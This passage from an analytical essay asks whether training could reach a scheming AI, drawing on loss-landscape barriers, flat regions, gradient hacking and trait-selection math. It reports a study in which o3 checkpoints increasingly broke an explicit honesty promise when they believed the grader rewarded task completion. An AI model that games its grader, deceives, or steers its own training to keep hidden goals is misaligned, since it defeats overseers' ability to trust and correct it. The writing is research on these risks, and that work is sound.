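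|---|---|---|
| 250 | −1.5 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.0005 |

The run leaves a basin with a curvature of 250 by the twelfth update, but it settles at the bottom of one with a curvature of 5, even if it starts near the rim. The loss beyond the rim doesn't affect either result, so the run would stay in the flat basin even if a schemer just outside it had the lowest loss of any model.

The threshold also applies to the schemer's basin, so if that basin has a curvature of 250, a run that lands in it will be thrown out again. A large learning rate therefore helps a run reach the schemer only if the ordinary basin is sharper than the threshold, the scheming one is flatter than the threshold, and the last jump happens to land in the scheming one. Even then, a real network's swings usually carry it to a flatter part of the same valley instead of out of it. Other optimizers have different limits. Muon,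 for instance, can step out of a flat valley if the valley is narrow enough.

No one appears to have measured whether the barriers around scheming are narrow and sharp or broad. A narrow barrier is imaginable in the gold-coin example, since the two models share almost all their machinery and differ in one restriction on a goal. But if a schemer needs new machinery, or a time horizon that extends past the end of training, many weights probably have to change together, and the barrier could be a long stretch of changes without benefit.

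*Neural Thickets* (2026) finds that models specialized in diverse tasks are dense around the pretrained weights. Its training method makes random guesses near those weights, keeps the ones that do well and combines their predictions. Finding so many useful specialists nearby is indirect evidence that a large change in behaviour need not require crossing a high loss barrier. But the model's text data already demonstrates skill at tasks many times over, and that may not be true of a hidden long-term goal.

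Updates are also usually far smaller in reinforcement learning, which encourages a model to acquire goals more than pretraining does. The long steps therefore occur mainly in pretraining, where the incentive to scheme seems weakest.

That is a reason to doubt that training jumps to a schemer, but it isn't proof. One update of reinforcement learning moves each weight by about a millionth. If all 10 billion weights in a model move that far, the model moves a Euclidean distance of about 0.1, which is short only if the valley is much wider than that in the same direction.

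Researchers could look for such barriers by training two models from one checkpoint, an ordinary one and a deliberate schemer, and measuring the training reward at points on the straight line between them. A dip on that line would not be enough to establish a barrier, because a curved path might avoid it, so they would also have to search for curved paths. If every path they found had a dip, they could use its width and curvature to judge whether a realistic step could cross it. The result might still be misleading, since a schemer built on purpose may be in a different part of parameter space from one that arises in ordinary training.

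### Are schemers in flat regions?

Large steps also affect which regions training can settle in, whether or not it crosses a barrier. They favour flat regions, so it matters whether schemers tend to be flatter or sharper than other models that perform equally well, but there is no direct evidence on this.

Carlsmith lists two considerations that might bear on this. Schemers may have simpler goals, because so many different goals lead to scheming that some of them are bound to be simple. But schemers also have to do extra reasoning, such as checking whether it is time to act, which makes them slower or more complicated. If simple mechanisms occupy flatter regions, which is uncertain, the first consideration is a reason to expect schemers in flatter regions and the second is a reason to expect them in sharper ones.

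Two models that give the same responses in every training situation have the same training loss, even if they would behave differently elsewhere. If a path of such models connects them, the loss is constant along it. The gradient then has no component along the path, but noise and the pull towards lower curvature could still cause drift. An argument from monotone descent doesn't rule this out, because the drift doesn't require the loss to rise.

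Flatness could also make a schemer harder to remove. Conjecture's *gradient hacking is extremely difficult* discusses models that try to steer their own training to keep their goals. It concedes that such a model could survive for a very long time, perhaps a whole training run, in an extremely flat region. For example, with a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent needs about 69,000 updates to halve an error in a direction with a curvature of 0.001.

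Conjecture's answer is better preconditioning, which rescales the steps to suit the landscape, as Adam does to some extent. A larger learning rate has two opposing effects here. It keeps training in flatter regions, but it also speeds up the removal of anything lingering there that harms the reward.

### A path that needs no jump

Barriers don't matter if a gradual path exists. The best evidence on whether one exists concerns *reward-seeking*, in which a model acts on what it believes its grader (the automated process that scores its responses) will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run trained only capabilities, not safety.

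A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint on invented documents, to make each believe that the grader rewards something other than what the developers want. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty, while the other's described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who prefer completing the task. Putting the same claims in the prompt would have worked less well, because the model might have disbelieved them or recognized a test.

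Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often they broke it.

| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward completion | Grader said to reward honesty | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late checkpoint was just as capable of keeping its promise, and did so nine times out of ten when it believed the grader wanted honesty. Only its sensitivity to the grader's supposed wishes had changed.

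Højmark and colleagues also ran 14 coding evaluations in which the grader supposedly preferred one coding style and users or developers another. The grader's influence trended upward over the run on average, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the conflict was between two authorities other than the grader, the results changed comparatively little.

This looks more like gradual growth than a jump. However, an average over many tasks can hide a sudden change in one of them, and checkpoints cannot show what happened between them. The experiment also measured behaviour, not the loss landscape, so it does not rule out a barrier. Still, explaining its results does not require a long step.

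Reward-seeking is not scheming, however. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as a model that wants high reward in the current episode, which requires no long-term goal. Højmark and colleagues' measure also counts models that seek the grader's approval to protect some other goal, and it cannot distinguish them from reward-seekers. In the two-variable model, the o3 run shows something like the growth of b, the awareness of training, during a stage when that awareness increases reward by itself. This supports half of Xu's argument but doesn't show whether a grows too, and Wheaton's estimate explicitly excludes models that simply optimize for reward.

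Carlsmith suggests that training could gradually turn a reward-seeker into a schemer if SGD strongly favours simple goals. If SGD favours speed, training could also turn a schemer into a reward-seeker, which spends no effort on long-term plans. In either case, the order in which these models first appear and the barriers between them would matter little.

Højmark and colleagues suggest that reward-seeking grows because following the grader is a general strategy that scores well in many environments. *Physics of RL* makes this precise in a toy model where reward-seeking reasoning starts out rare but comes to dominate if the training environments are varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety this takes, and the threshold is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

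*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026) introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which describes quantitatively which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. Arguments about these pressures have so far been mostly qualitative, and the framework aims to provide a common basis for testing them. The researchers also tested it on real training pipelines.

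A rare trait can become common without a jump. Suppose one response in a million contains a certain kind of reasoning, and every update raises its odds by 1%. It then appears in half of all responses after about 1,390 updates, and its share never grows by more than a quarter of a percentage point per update. Real training would probably be slower at the start, because few sampled responses would contain the reasoning.

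Whether an account of this type assumes small steps depends on what it sets out to predict. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. Let z be 1 for a response that shows the trait and 0 for one that does not, and let r be the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Then

change in the average of z = Cov(r, z)

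where Cov is the covariance over the model's responses before the update. For example, take four equally likely responses, two of which show the trait. If an update changes the probabilities of those two to 0.30 and 0.28, and of the others to 0.22 and 0.20, the trait's share rises from 0.50 to 0.58. The covariance is 0.08, as it should be.

This equation is an identity, so it holds for steps of any length, provided that every response the model can give after the update already had some probability before it. We need to assume small steps only when predicting r from the rewards, which usually means keeping the first-order effect of the update and ignoring curvature. A long step can make that prediction inaccurate.

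*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* illustrates the equation with a simple policy that chooses from a finite list of actions. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but the trait still became more common when it was positively correlated with quality, and rarer when the correlation was negative. If none of the actions showed the trait, its frequency could not change.

A long-term goal that never affects a response during training resembles that last case, because rewards for responses cannot select it directly. In a neural network, training could still strengthen the goal if the weights that produce it also produce something that earns reward, such as close attention to the grader. That would be a gradual path to a schemer, and a smaller learning rate would not block it.
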